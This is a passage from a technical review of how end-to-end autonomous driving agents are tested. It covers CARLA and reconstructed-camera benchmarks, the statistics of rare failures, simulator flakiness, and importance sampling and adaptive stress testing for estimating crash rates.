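Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to associate particular CARLA objects with particular reactions, and don't check whether the space ahead is free. PlanT 2.0 provides the strongest evidence because it receives object positions directly, which rules out missed detections as the cause of its failures.

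Gerstenecker and colleagues had already found these shortcuts in an earlier study of PlanT 2.0, by editing single scenes and observing how the plan changed. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane or to the side of the road, the planner still steered as if the site blocked its own lane. When they placed the car closer to an obstacle, the planner kept its usual gradual lane change, which now led into the obstacle. They trace both faults to the training data, which contains few kinds of obstacles and an expert that always changes lanes along nearly the same curve. Fail2Drive then confirmed in closed loop that the planner reacts to cones and swerves for sites that aren't in its way.

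The experiments by Bulat and colleagues suggest that some agents do respond to free space, but only around certain objects. TFv6 usually stopped when the gap between the two parked cars was narrower than about 2.8 metres, the width below which it could no longer pass cleanly. When a vending machine and street barriers formed the gap, TFv6 drove on at every width down to 2.3 metres, scraping the barriers at the narrower ones. At 2.5 metres, it therefore stopped in the first scene but not in the second. The two scenes differ in more than their objects, so this doesn't prove that the objects made the difference.

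Unfamiliar objects don't always cause failures. In another of their tests, 14 different objects stood at the roadside, each reaching half a metre into the lane, with plenty of room to pass. All five learned agents and the expert drove past 12 of them without contact in every run, including a dog house, a trampoline and a playground slide. But avoiding contact is weak evidence that an agent noticed the object, since there may have been enough room to drive straight on.

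An agent may fail because it lacks knowledge of free space, or because it notices an obstacle but has no suitable response, as when TransFuser++ detected the vehicle across the road and kept going. The tests of *AutoAgent0* with SparseDriveV2 help separate these causes. The success rates in the table are averages over familiar and changed routes.

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
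|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a check that rejects unsafe paths | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the check and better detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With the check, better detection and recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Rejecting unsafe paths prevented most collisions, but the car could then only brake, so it succeeded on slightly fewer routes. Better detection and recovery manoeuvres each added roughly 10 percentage points or more to the success rate. This agent, at least, seems to fail partly because it detects hazards poorly and partly because it has few ways to respond to them.

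An agent's failure can also come from the expert it learned from. Bulat and colleagues moved a vending machine 0.5 to 0.7 metres into the lane, leaving at least 2.3 metres free. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, as did TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from that expert's demonstrations. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD passed cleanly in some runs, so the gap was passable.

### Graphics, sample size and the choice of hazards

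SimLingo's driving score falls from 85.1 on Bench2Drive to 42.3 on HiDrive, but different graphics, rather than new hazards, may explain part of the drop. According to Xia and colleagues, all ten agents were trained on Bench2Drive's data, which comes from an older version of CARLA with different lighting and textures. Scores are low even on the Basic set, which largely covers skills that Bench2Drive also tests, as one would expect if the new graphics alone made driving harder. Running Bench2Drive's routes in the new version of CARLA would show how much the graphics affect scores. Fail2Drive avoids the problem because both routes in a pair use the same graphics.

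Xia and colleagues also credit language models with making agents more robust, because KnowVal, SimLingo and Orion lead their HiDrive ranking. But SimLingo and Orion already did better than the other agents on Bench2Drive, according to scores collected by Ling and colleagues. Without KnowVal, the agents rank almost identically on the two benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.93). HiDrive therefore gives little reason to think that language models help with unfamiliar hazards in particular, and SimLingo's large drop on Fail2Drive is evidence against that idea.

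Both benchmarks have few routes for each kind of hazard, with about six pairs per class in Fail2Drive and about 3.5 routes per scenario in HiDrive. SimLingo's 87 percent collision rate with pedestrians in the lane would match 13 collisions in 15 runs, and its rise in stop-sign violations from 6 to 33 percent would match an increase from 1 to 6 in 18 runs. Samples this small can reveal an agent that fails at every wall, but smaller differences between agents on a single class could easily be due to chance.

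The average drop also depends on which hazards the designers chose. Fail2Drive's 22.8 percent drop would have been larger for the same agents if the benchmark had included more walls with a road printed on them and fewer harmless distractions. Few drivers will ever meet such a wall, while pedestrians walking in the lane and roadworks with a missing sign are much more plausible. An agent's results on those classes are therefore a better measure of its safety than the average is.

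## How much a benchmark run can show about rare failures

A benchmark samples an agent's driving, so part of every score is luck. If each of $n$ routes is an independent trial with the same chance of success, a measured success rate $\hat p$ has an approximate 95% confidence interval of

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated tests. If an agent succeeds on 70 percent of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 76 percent.

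When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues re-ran published agents, SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 70.0 percent of routes and SimLingo on 71.2 percent. The margin of error for the difference between two agents is larger than for one agent's success rate. Here it is about 8.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 10-point SimLingo lead to a 7-point deficit. Shrinking that margin to 1.2 points, the observed difference, would take about 11,000 routes per agent. Small development sets give much less precise estimates. UniAD and VAD each passed three of the ten routes in Dev10, which is compatible with any true success rate from 7 to 65 percent.

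### Bounds on failures that never appeared

The formula breaks down when an agent passes every route, because it then gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate $p$ that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n.$$

| Routes driven without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
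|---|---|
| 5 (one Bench2Drive scenario type) | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 220 (all of Bench2Drive) | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that passes all five pedestrian routes of one type could therefore still hit the pedestrian in almost half of such encounters. Failures are more informative, since by the same reasoning an agent that fails all five has a failure rate of at least 55 percent.

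Both cases appear in the results of *MOVER* (2026), which presents an agent that learns which parts of a scene to weight most in its planning. In one run, the agent failed 22 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes. It didn't yield to an emergency vehicle on any of the five routes that test this, so it probably fails that scenario nearly every time. It also hit a pedestrian on one route, but the 95% interval for that rate is 0.01 to 2.5 percent, which is too wide to be of much use.

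### Why the routes are not independent

These calculations assume that the 220 routes are independent. But the five routes of each scenario type share a script, so an agent that fails one is more likely to fail the others. If outcomes within a type have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ routes in groups of $m$ carry as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent routes. With $m=5$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.5, Bench2Drive's 220 routes carry as much information as about 73 independent ones, and the 6-point margin grows to 10.5 points.

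The effect can be extreme in generated tests. The review *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios, only four of which were distinct. The rest differed in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

One remedy is to treat related routes as a single unit. Sahu and colleagues ran each of their work-zone layouts in three kinds of weather. They compared their best agent with SimLingo using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results and records how much the average changes. They drew whole layouts, so all three weather versions stayed together. This reduced about 200 routes to 64 independent units. Their agent led by 5.0 points in driving score, but the interval ran from −2.9 to +13.0, so the lead could be chance. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a study of driving metrics, does the same with recorded data by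 drawing whole driving logs as well as single scenes.

Uncertainty is smaller if we only want to predict how an agent would do on the same 220 routes again. An agent that always passes the same 154 routes and always fails the other 66 will score 70.0 percent every time. Real agents come fairly close to this. *MOVER* reports results for four agents, each trained three times, and their success rates had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.2 points. Independent trials would have given 2.0 to 2.8 points. Most routes therefore seem to have a stable outcome, as we would expect if agents have consistent weaknesses.

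However, stable results on a fixed set of routes don't carry over to other roads. Designers chose the 220 Bench2Drive routes instead of drawing them at random from real traffic. Repeating them can measure an agent's benchmark score very precisely without showing how the agent would handle a junction that the benchmark lacks.

### Why the same agent gets different scores

Results vary for three main reasons: the simulator doesn't repeat itself exactly, the background traffic differs, and retraining produces a different agent.

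In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) isolated the variation between runs that comes from the simulator. They cut the routes of the first CARLA Leaderboard into 128 segments and ran TransFuser++ ten times on each, with its weights frozen. On 40 segments (31 percent), the infraction counts changed between runs. At one four-way stop, the car sometimes crossed safely, sometimes deadlocked with another car, and sometimes crashed. Collisions with vehicles varied more than any other infraction.

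Some of this variation came from the simulator rather than the driving. On the most unstable segment, the agent drove through a street barrier every time, but CARLA counted between zero and five collisions. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect several causes, including rounding errors, the order in which parallel tasks finish, and a game engine built for speed. A different agent in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave identical results in all ten runs of 200 scenarios.

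Repeated runs of the same scenario in CARLA can give different results, and the problem is not limited to old versions of the simulator. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed, the number that is supposed to fix the random choices of simulated traffic, and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics diverged. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even when the seed stays the same. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* found that even the sensor data can differ for the same simulation state, and therefore ran each test case five times.

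A perfectly repeatable simulator would make debugging easier, but it wouldn't make a single run more informative about risk. If a shift of a few centimetres determines whether the car crashes at the four-way stop, the agent is unreliable there, but ten identical runs would all give the same result. Evaluators using a repeatable simulator therefore need to vary the starting conditions deliberately to expose this unreliability.

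Retraining an agent can affect its results more than the simulator does. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained agents by trial and error in MetaDrive and tested each on 50 drives. On the easiest setting, the share of drives that ended in catastrophe ranged from 8 to 50 percent among agents trained with the same method but different seeds. The *MOVER* figures show far less variation among imitation-trained agents on Bench2Drive.

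Driving scores typically vary by 1 to 2 points between runs on Bench2Drive. The LEAD *FAQ* gives 5 to 7 points for Longest6 v2 and about 1 for the Town13 routes. The original Longest6 has only 36 routes. If v2 has the same number, the smaller number of routes alone would raise Bench2Drive's 1 to 2 points to between 2.5 and 5, and the many hazards on each route probably account for the rest. The variation on Town13 looks small only because scores there are so low. TFv6 scores 3.5 there, so one point is more than a quarter of its score.

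Uncertainty about a training method also depends on how researchers divide their runs among trained agents. Suppose retraining and rerunning each add a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Nine runs of one trained agent leave an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2/9} = 1.6$ points, because they average out only the variation from rerunning. Three runs of each of three trained agents reduce it to $\sqrt{1.5^2/3 + 1.5^2/9} = 1.0$ point.

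Papers vary widely in how they repeat runs and report uncertainty. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained each version of its agent three times and based each result on nine runs. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow spoken-style instructions, bases its main closed-loop comparisons on one fixed evaluation seed per track. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) calculates its intervals across trained agents rather than individual drives, which is the right choice for a claim about a training method. With only three agents, such intervals are wide because three values are too few to estimate the spread between agents well.

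### Comparing two agents route by route

When two agents drive the same routes, researchers can compare them on each route. Only the routes where one agent passes and the other fails help to separate them. Suppose agent A passes 154 of 220 routes and agent B passes 165, a difference of 5 points. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that difference is 8.3 points, so B's lead could be due to chance. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

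| | Similar agents | Dissimilar agents |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 150 | 114 |
| Only A passes | 4 | 40 |
| Only B passes | 15 | 51 |
| Both fail | 51 | 15 |
| B's lead, with 95% interval | 5.0 points (1.2 to 8.8) | 5.0 points (−3.5 to 13.5) |

For the similar agents, B does better on 15 of the 19 routes where their results differ. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 percent of the time. For the dissimilar agents, comparing route by route is no more sensitive than comparing totals. Pairing therefore helps most when researchers change one part of an agent and want to know whether the change improved it. It requires results for each route, which papers often leave out.

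In a paired comparison based on one run, an unstable route can still look like a real difference. *MOVER* compares three pairs of runs, matched by training seed. Its agent beat a control version in every pair, by two, one and five routes, for an average lead of 1.2 percentage points (interval −1.1 to 3.6). Three wins out of three are weak evidence, because one of two equally good agents would win all three pairs a quarter of the time. The paper calls the gain consistent in direction but "not statistically resolved".

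### From benchmark failures to failures per mile

A precise failure rate on a benchmark is still not a rate on the road. Adding up exposure rate $e_i$ times failure probability $p_i$ over all situations gives the number of failures per mile:

$$\lambda = \sum_i e_i\,p_i.$$

A benchmark can estimate $p_i$, the probability that the agent fails in a situation the benchmark stages, but it gives no information about $e_i$, how often that situation arises on the road. If a situation arises once in 100,000 miles and the agent fails in it one time in five, it leads to one failure every 500,000 miles. If it arose once in 10,000 miles, an agent with the same benchmark score would fail in it once every 50,000 miles.

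Without exposure rates, a benchmark can even rank two agents in the wrong order. In the example below, agent A has the weakness just described, agent B has a milder weakness in a common situation, and both handle everything else perfectly.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| How often the situation arises | Once in 100,000 miles | Once in 100 miles |
| Probability of failure | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
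| Miles per failure | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of passing all five benchmark routes | 33% | 95% |

Agent B will usually get the better score, although it fails 50 times as often on the road.

Uncertainty in $p_i$ also carries over to the estimated failure rate. If the estimate of one in five comes from a single failure on five routes, the 95% interval for $p_i$ runs from 0.5 to 72 percent. The agent could fail anywhere from once in 140,000 miles to once in 20 million miles. The exposure rate also has to match the staged version of the event. Pedestrians step out 12 metres ahead of a car less often than they step out somewhere on the street, and an agent is more likely to fail when they step out that close. Situations that nobody thought to stage add an unknown amount to the sum.

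### The miles needed on real roads

Driving on real roads avoids the problem because situations occur at their natural rates, but it takes a very long time. Suppose human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the US figure. By the rule of $3/n$, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher than the human rate. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take almost 14 years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 fatal crashes, or nearly 10 billion miles at the human rate.

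Kalra and Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites their conclusion that a convincing demonstration would take hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. Software updates add to the difficulty, because miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

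Simulation removes the danger but not the arithmetic. To estimate a failure probability $p$ with a relative error of $\epsilon$ (one standard deviation), plain random sampling needs about

$$N \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

runs. For a probability of 1 in 100,000 and an error of 10 percent, that is 10 million runs. At 30 seconds each, they would take one machine more than nine years even if CARLA ran in real time, and it often runs slower.

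### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by staging dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for having done so. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of conditions $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ their probability in the test. The estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{failure in run } i\}\;\frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

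Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, the pedestrian steps out at very short range, and that the agent fails in half of those encounters and no others. Its failure probability is then 0.0005 per encounter, and a run of 1,000 randomly sampled encounters would have a 61 percent chance of including no failures.

If the test now uses short range in half of its runs, about 500 of 1,000 runs are at short range, and about 250 of those fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005, with a relative error of about 5.5 percent. Plain sampling would need roughly 670,000 runs to reach the same relative error.

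The method works badly if the test distribution neglects some kinds of failure, as *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns. Suppose the agent also misses 1 in 2,000 pedestrians at ordinary range, perhaps because of dark clothing, which doubles its true failure probability to 0.001. The 500 ordinary-range runs have a 78 percent chance of containing no such failure. In that case, the estimate will stay near 0.0005 with a misleadingly small error, because the weights can't correct for failures that the test never produced.

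Researchers rarely know in advance which conditions are dangerous, so they adapt the test distribution as they run simulations. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of situations, selects the most dangerous few percent, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats. They first had to model ordinary traffic from highway video, because the estimate depends on $p_0$ just as the sum over situations depends on exposure rates. Any error in that model directly affects the estimate. On a simulated highway, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

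Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used a related method, multilevel splitting, to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system sold for ordinary cars. It approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events:

1. The software simulates many situations from the traffic model and ranks them by a safety measure, such as the shortest time to collision.
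2. It discards the safest ones and notes what share remains.
3. It replaces the discarded situations with copies of the remaining ones, then varies each copy at random in a way that respects the traffic model.
4. It repeats these steps with a stricter limit each time until it reaches the level that counts as a failure.

The failure probability is the product of the shares that remain at each step. If a tenth remains at each of five steps, the probability is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000, even though no step involves an event rarer than 1 in 10.

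Norden and colleagues estimated that OpenPilot fails once per 1,250 miles of highway driving, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need. At that rate, the 10 million miles OpenPilot had driven on public roads would have included 8,000 failures, yet few incidents were publicly known. Human drivers supervise OpenPilot and may have stepped in, or the simulation may have been harsher than real traffic, and the estimate alone doesn't show which.

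### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a system fail. A second learning program, the adversary, controls disturbances such as sensor noise. At every step, it receives more reward for disturbances that are more likely to occur naturally. If the run ends without a collision, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the car avoided one. Unlike a search for any crash at all, this method favours plausible crashes.

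Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise patterns found so far.

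| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The 94.6 percent measures how well the adversary learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash. The 2,000 runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.15 percent on the failure rate under random noise. The stress test found many versions of essentially one failure, while the diffusion method found fewer failures that were more varied and far more probable. In four of the diffusion method's nine collisions, the truck could no longer brake hard enough by the end to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

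Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2023, combines a trained adversary with importance weights. An adversary learns nothing from most moments in traffic because they are uneventful, so the method removes them from the training data and joins the critical moments together. The adversary controls background vehicles that drive normally most of the time and occasionally make a dangerous manoeuvre. The weights then convert the crash rate in these tests into the rate expected in natural driving. Feng and colleagues tested a real car on test tracks with simulated traffic around it and reported evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary driving.

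### Agents that drive from camera images

Few of these results concern the kind of agent that Bench2Drive tests. O'Kelly and colleagues came closest by testing an end-to-end learned driving policy in a simulator that renders images, but only on a highway. OpenPilot uses a camera but has separate modules for perception, planning and control. Warner and colleagues added noise to the positions of other vehicles, which has no direct equivalent in an agent that never computes those positions. None of these studies gives a failure rate per mile for an agent such as SimLingo or TFv6.

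In principle, importance sampling needs only the outcome of each run, so the agent's design doesn't matter. The hard part is specifying $p_0$, the distribution of ordinary traffic. For a camera agent, it has to cover lighting, clothing, road surfaces and everything else that changes the image. With many variables, the weights also vary widely, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. If 100 independent variables each contribute a ratio of 1.1, the combined weight is nearly 14,000.

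In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods that includes practitioners' views, engineers in industry reported that they already use techniques similar to multilevel splitting and named the large number of scenario variables as a key limitation. Recent theory addresses parts of the problem. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) develops simpler test distributions for problems with many variables, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error guarantees that hold for a limited number of runs.

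Many weaknesses of current agents can be measured without methods such as importance sampling. If an agent fails a staged situation one time in five, about 400 varied runs are enough to estimate its failure probability with a 10 percent relative error. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the same relative error would take about a million runs, and importance sampling would be worthwhile. In both cases, converting the result into a rate per mile still requires data on how often the situation occurs in real traffic.

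## Closed-loop tests built from real camera recordings

CARLA's streets are computer-generated, so an agent trained on real footage needs retraining on CARLA's images before testing. Other benchmarks use software to build a 3D scene from a real car's camera recordings, and the agent drives through it with the weights it learned from real images.

### How a recording becomes a drivable scene

NeuroNCAP uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that stores the colour and density of every point in a scene. To draw a pixel, the renderer adds up these values along the line of sight. HUGSIM, which Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, built from four collections of recordings, uses Gaussian splatting. This method represents the scene as millions of soft-edged, semi-transparent blobs. The renderer sorts the blobs along the line of sight from near to far and blends their colours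 $c_i$ according to their opacities $\alpha_i$:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.7 and the one behind it 0.9, they supply 70 and 27 percent of the pixel's colour. Splatting is much faster than rendering with a NeRF. On the same graphics card, HUGSIM draws 89 frames per second with splatting, while the NeRF behind NeuroNCAP draws 2.6.

HUGSIM and NeuroNCAP both store moving vehicles separately from the background, so designers can delete a car, move it into the agent's lane or add a new one. The camera often records only one side of a vehicle, so HUGSIM inserts cars photographed from all sides, while NeuroNCAP mirrors the visible half.

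The test then follows the same cycle as a CARLA test, but a simple motion model replaces the game engine's physics. That model doesn't include friction or suspension, so it can't reproduce a skid on a wet road.

### Where the images go wrong

A reconstruction only has to match the recorded images, which it can do even if its geometry is wrong. For example, to a camera mounted 1.5 metres above the road, a lane marking 15 metres ahead looks identical to a blob 12 metres ahead and 30 centimetres above the road. But if the agent moves 1 metre to the side, the blob appears about 25 centimetres from where the marking should be. HUGSIM reduces such errors by forcing the road surface to be nearly flat within small patches.

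Nobody can check these new views pixel by pixel because no camera recorded them, so Zhou and colleagues compared the rendered images as a group with real ones. HUGSIM's images were closer to the real ones than those of two other methods, but they report that it still renders poorly when the view is far from the recording or very close to objects. An agent gets such views when it swerves or is about to crash. The images may also get worse the further an agent drifts, which would make its errors compound faster than on a real road.

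Ljungbergh and colleagues tested how much NeuroNCAP's rendering affected the agents. Along the recorded paths, UniAD's average planning error over three seconds was 1.24 metres with rendered images and 1.16 with the originals. This small difference is reassuring only for views near the recording, so they also checked how often the agents detected the inserted vehicle during the staged tests. In head-on tests, UniAD detected it 97 percent of the time at 15 to 25 metres and 83 percent at 5 to 15 metres. Poor images can't explain most of its crashes, since it usually detected the vehicle in time to react.

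### NeuroNCAP's collision courses

NeuroNCAP, released in 2024, puts the agent on course to hit another vehicle in about four seconds. The other vehicle is stopped in the agent's lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. Ljungbergh and colleagues designed the scenarios by hand from 14 nuScenes sequences and ran each 100 times, with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

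| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network's own plan | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| UniAD, corrected plan | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD, network's own plan | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| VAD, corrected plan | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |

The braking rule keeps the car at constant speed and brakes when an object ahead is less than two seconds away. It avoids most stationary vehicles using the same detections as UniAD, so UniAD's repeated crashes into them come mainly from its planning. A separate step corrects the plans by moving waypoints away from detected objects. This step helps, but it moves each waypoint independently and sometimes steers the car into the other vehicle and speeds it up just before impact.

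Later agents have improved on these results. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a NeuroNCAP score of 2.38 out of 5 for its agent in head-on tests, compared with 1.44 for the corrected VAD. The score gives partial credit for a slower impact, so it doesn't show how many crashes the agent avoided.

### HUGSIM's four difficulty levels

HUGSIM has more than 400 scenarios at four levels:

- **Easy:** The street is mostly static, or other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.
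- **Medium:** A vehicle ahead is stationary, drives slowly or stops suddenly.
- **Hard:** Vehicles reverse towards the agent, or an oncoming driver tries to hit it.
- **Extreme:** The attacker replans more often and chooses more dangerous paths, a vehicle cuts in, or several reverse at once.

The score multiplies route completion $R_c$ by the average quality of the driving over all $T$ time steps:

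$$HD = R_c \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} NC_t \cdot DAC_t \cdot \frac{5\,TTC_t + 2\,C_t}{7}$$

*Latent-WAM++* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores in the table, which were collected in November 2026 for the paper's own agent and five others. None of the agents trained on HUGSIM. Scores are out of 100. $NC$ measures avoiding collisions, $DAC$ staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ keeping a safe time to collision, and $C$ comfort.

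| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 24.3 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| LTF | 52.8 | 24.6 | 19.8 | 8.1 | 24.8 |
| MeanFuser | 67.1 | 24.3 | 21.5 | 11.0 | 28.4 |
| Latent-WAM | 72.5 | 24.0 | 12.2 | 18.1 | 28.9 |
| UniAD | 48.7 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 14.3 | 28.9 |
| Latent-WAM++ | 68.9 | 26.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 30.1 |

Latent-WAM++ beats UniAD, an agent from 2023, only on the easy level. UniAD does better on the other three levels, where something threatens the car. Zhou and colleagues attribute UniAD's relative strength to the same kind of plan correction that NeuroNCAP tested.

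Most agents' scores drop furthest between the easy and medium levels, where the hazards are ordinary, such as a stopped car. A low score on the hard and extreme levels is more difficult to interpret, because a determined attacker can create crashes no driver could avoid. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that detect the vehicle ahead, do nothing, and then turn sharply at very close range. They also found agents that always predict open road ahead, whatever the cameras show. They attribute this to training on recordings in which the car never crashes and almost always has room to continue.

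Scores also depend heavily on which recordings a scene comes from. In the original tests, UniAD scored 4.7 on easy scenes from KITTI-360 but 17.1 on extreme scenes from Waymo. KITTI-360 has narrow streets lined with parked cars, and its images look different from those UniAD was trained on, so the lower score could come from the difficult streets, the unfamiliar images, or both.

### Newer agents and incompatible HUGSIM scores

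*PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall score of 38.7 for an agent that predicts the parts of the future scene most useful for planning. The agent scores 35.6 on the hard level and 22.0 on the extreme level, so its gain isn't confined to easy scenes.

In *Argus*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to drive without imitating people. It first drove for 5 million simulated hours against copies of itself, in a world of flat-coloured shapes, then learned to interpret realistic images from 25 hours of reconstructed camera views. On HUGSIM, it outscored every other camera-based agent in the paper's comparison, although none of those 25 hours came from HUGSIM. The agent had practised recovering from its own mistakes, which recordings of human driving rarely allow. The result fits the view that a lack of closed-loop experience causes many of the other agents' crashes,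 although the agents differ in other ways too.

Published HUGSIM scores often come from different sets of scenarios. *DriveWLA* (2026) uses 436 scenarios, 80 of them easy, while *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) uses 345, 49 of them easy. Zhang and colleagues' scores for UniAD and Latent-WAM++ match the mix of difficulty levels in the larger set. If both models kept the same score at each level, the smaller set's mix would cut Latent-WAM++'s lead over UniAD from 1.2 points to 0.1.

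*TerraTransfer* (2026) uses only the 88 scenarios from nuScenes and calculates two of the sub-scores differently. LTF scores 36 in this setup, 11 points more than in the table above, and the paper's own agent scores 49. That agent drives cautiously and loses points for not getting far enough. *DriveTTO* (2026) gives the controller 50 milliseconds of real time to find its steering commands, so results can depend on the computer's speed and differ between repeated runs.

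### Gen-NCAP's generated hazards

In Gen-NCAP, Li and colleagues create hazards from text prompts. Image and 3D generators produce a car from a prompt such as "a white car is driving directly ahead", and language models set its size and its path through the scene. A video model then cleans up flaws in each rendered frame, such as places where the new car doesn't blend with the street. The benchmark has 300 scenarios of eight types, built on 47 nuScenes clips.

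If each agent drove each scenario once, the published collision rates correspond to whole numbers of crashes: 255 for DiffusionDrive, 256 for VAD, 259 for UniAD and 263 for SparseDrive. DiffusionDrive has the lowest overall rate, with one crash fewer than VAD, but the two do worse on different scenario types. In the type labelled CPF, which probably means a pedestrian in front of the car, DiffusionDrive crashed in all 44 scenarios and VAD in 39. In another type, probably head-on scenarios, DiffusionDrive crashed in 28 of 35 and VAD in 33.

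All four agents are from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Li and colleagues also trained VAD further on their generated scenes, which cut its collision rate on NeuroNCAP only slightly, from 90 to 85 percent, even though the hazards were of a similar kind.

### Real traffic with generated or simulated images

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, don't reconstruct the street at all. Their platform takes recorded traffic from Waymo and generates camera images from the positions of lanes and vehicles. Each test has two runs:

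1. The agent drives among vehicles that repeat their recorded movements, and the software records its path.
2. A prediction model proposes 32 plausible paths for one nearby vehicle.
3. The software picks a path that is likely in real traffic, smooth, and leads to an early collision with the agent's recorded path.
4. The agent drives again while the vehicle follows the chosen path.

Across 500 traffic segments, UniAD's completion rate fell from 86.7 percent in the first run to 39.8 percent in the second, and VAD's fell from 80.6 to 40.8 percent. The generated images are a weakness of the test, because UniAD's detection accuracy on them was about half its accuracy on real photographs (18.5 versus 37.9). Both runs use the same image generator, so the drop is better evidence than either completion rate alone. But an agent that detects objects poorly in these images may also handle an attacker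 worse than it would on a real road.

Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* worried that a platform with this many stages would be too complex. They were more interested in its image generator, particularly if it could also produce LiDAR data.

DriveE2E uses CARLA to recreate 800 traffic scenarios recorded at intersections, so the traffic is real but the images are computer graphics. The images stay intact wherever the agent drives, but the benchmark covers only intersections.

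### NAVSIM's single plan

NAVSIM is a halfway form between an open-loop and a closed-loop test. It simulates a single four-second plan against recorded traffic, so a driver whom the agent cuts off doesn't brake. The score for each scene is

$$PDMS = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ here counts only collisions that are the agent's fault, and $EP$ measures progress. A plan that causes a collision with another road user scores zero, while one that breaks no rule but makes no progress scores 58 out of 100.

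NAVSIM v2 adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, and it includes lane keeping in the average. It waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. It also restarts the agent from positions near the recorded path, with changes in heading and speed, using views rendered before the test with Gaussian splatting. The agent plans again from each position, and the restarts closest to where its first plan would have taken it count most. This gives some information about whether an agent can recover from being off-centre, but the agent still never faces the accumulated effects of a whole series of its own decisions.

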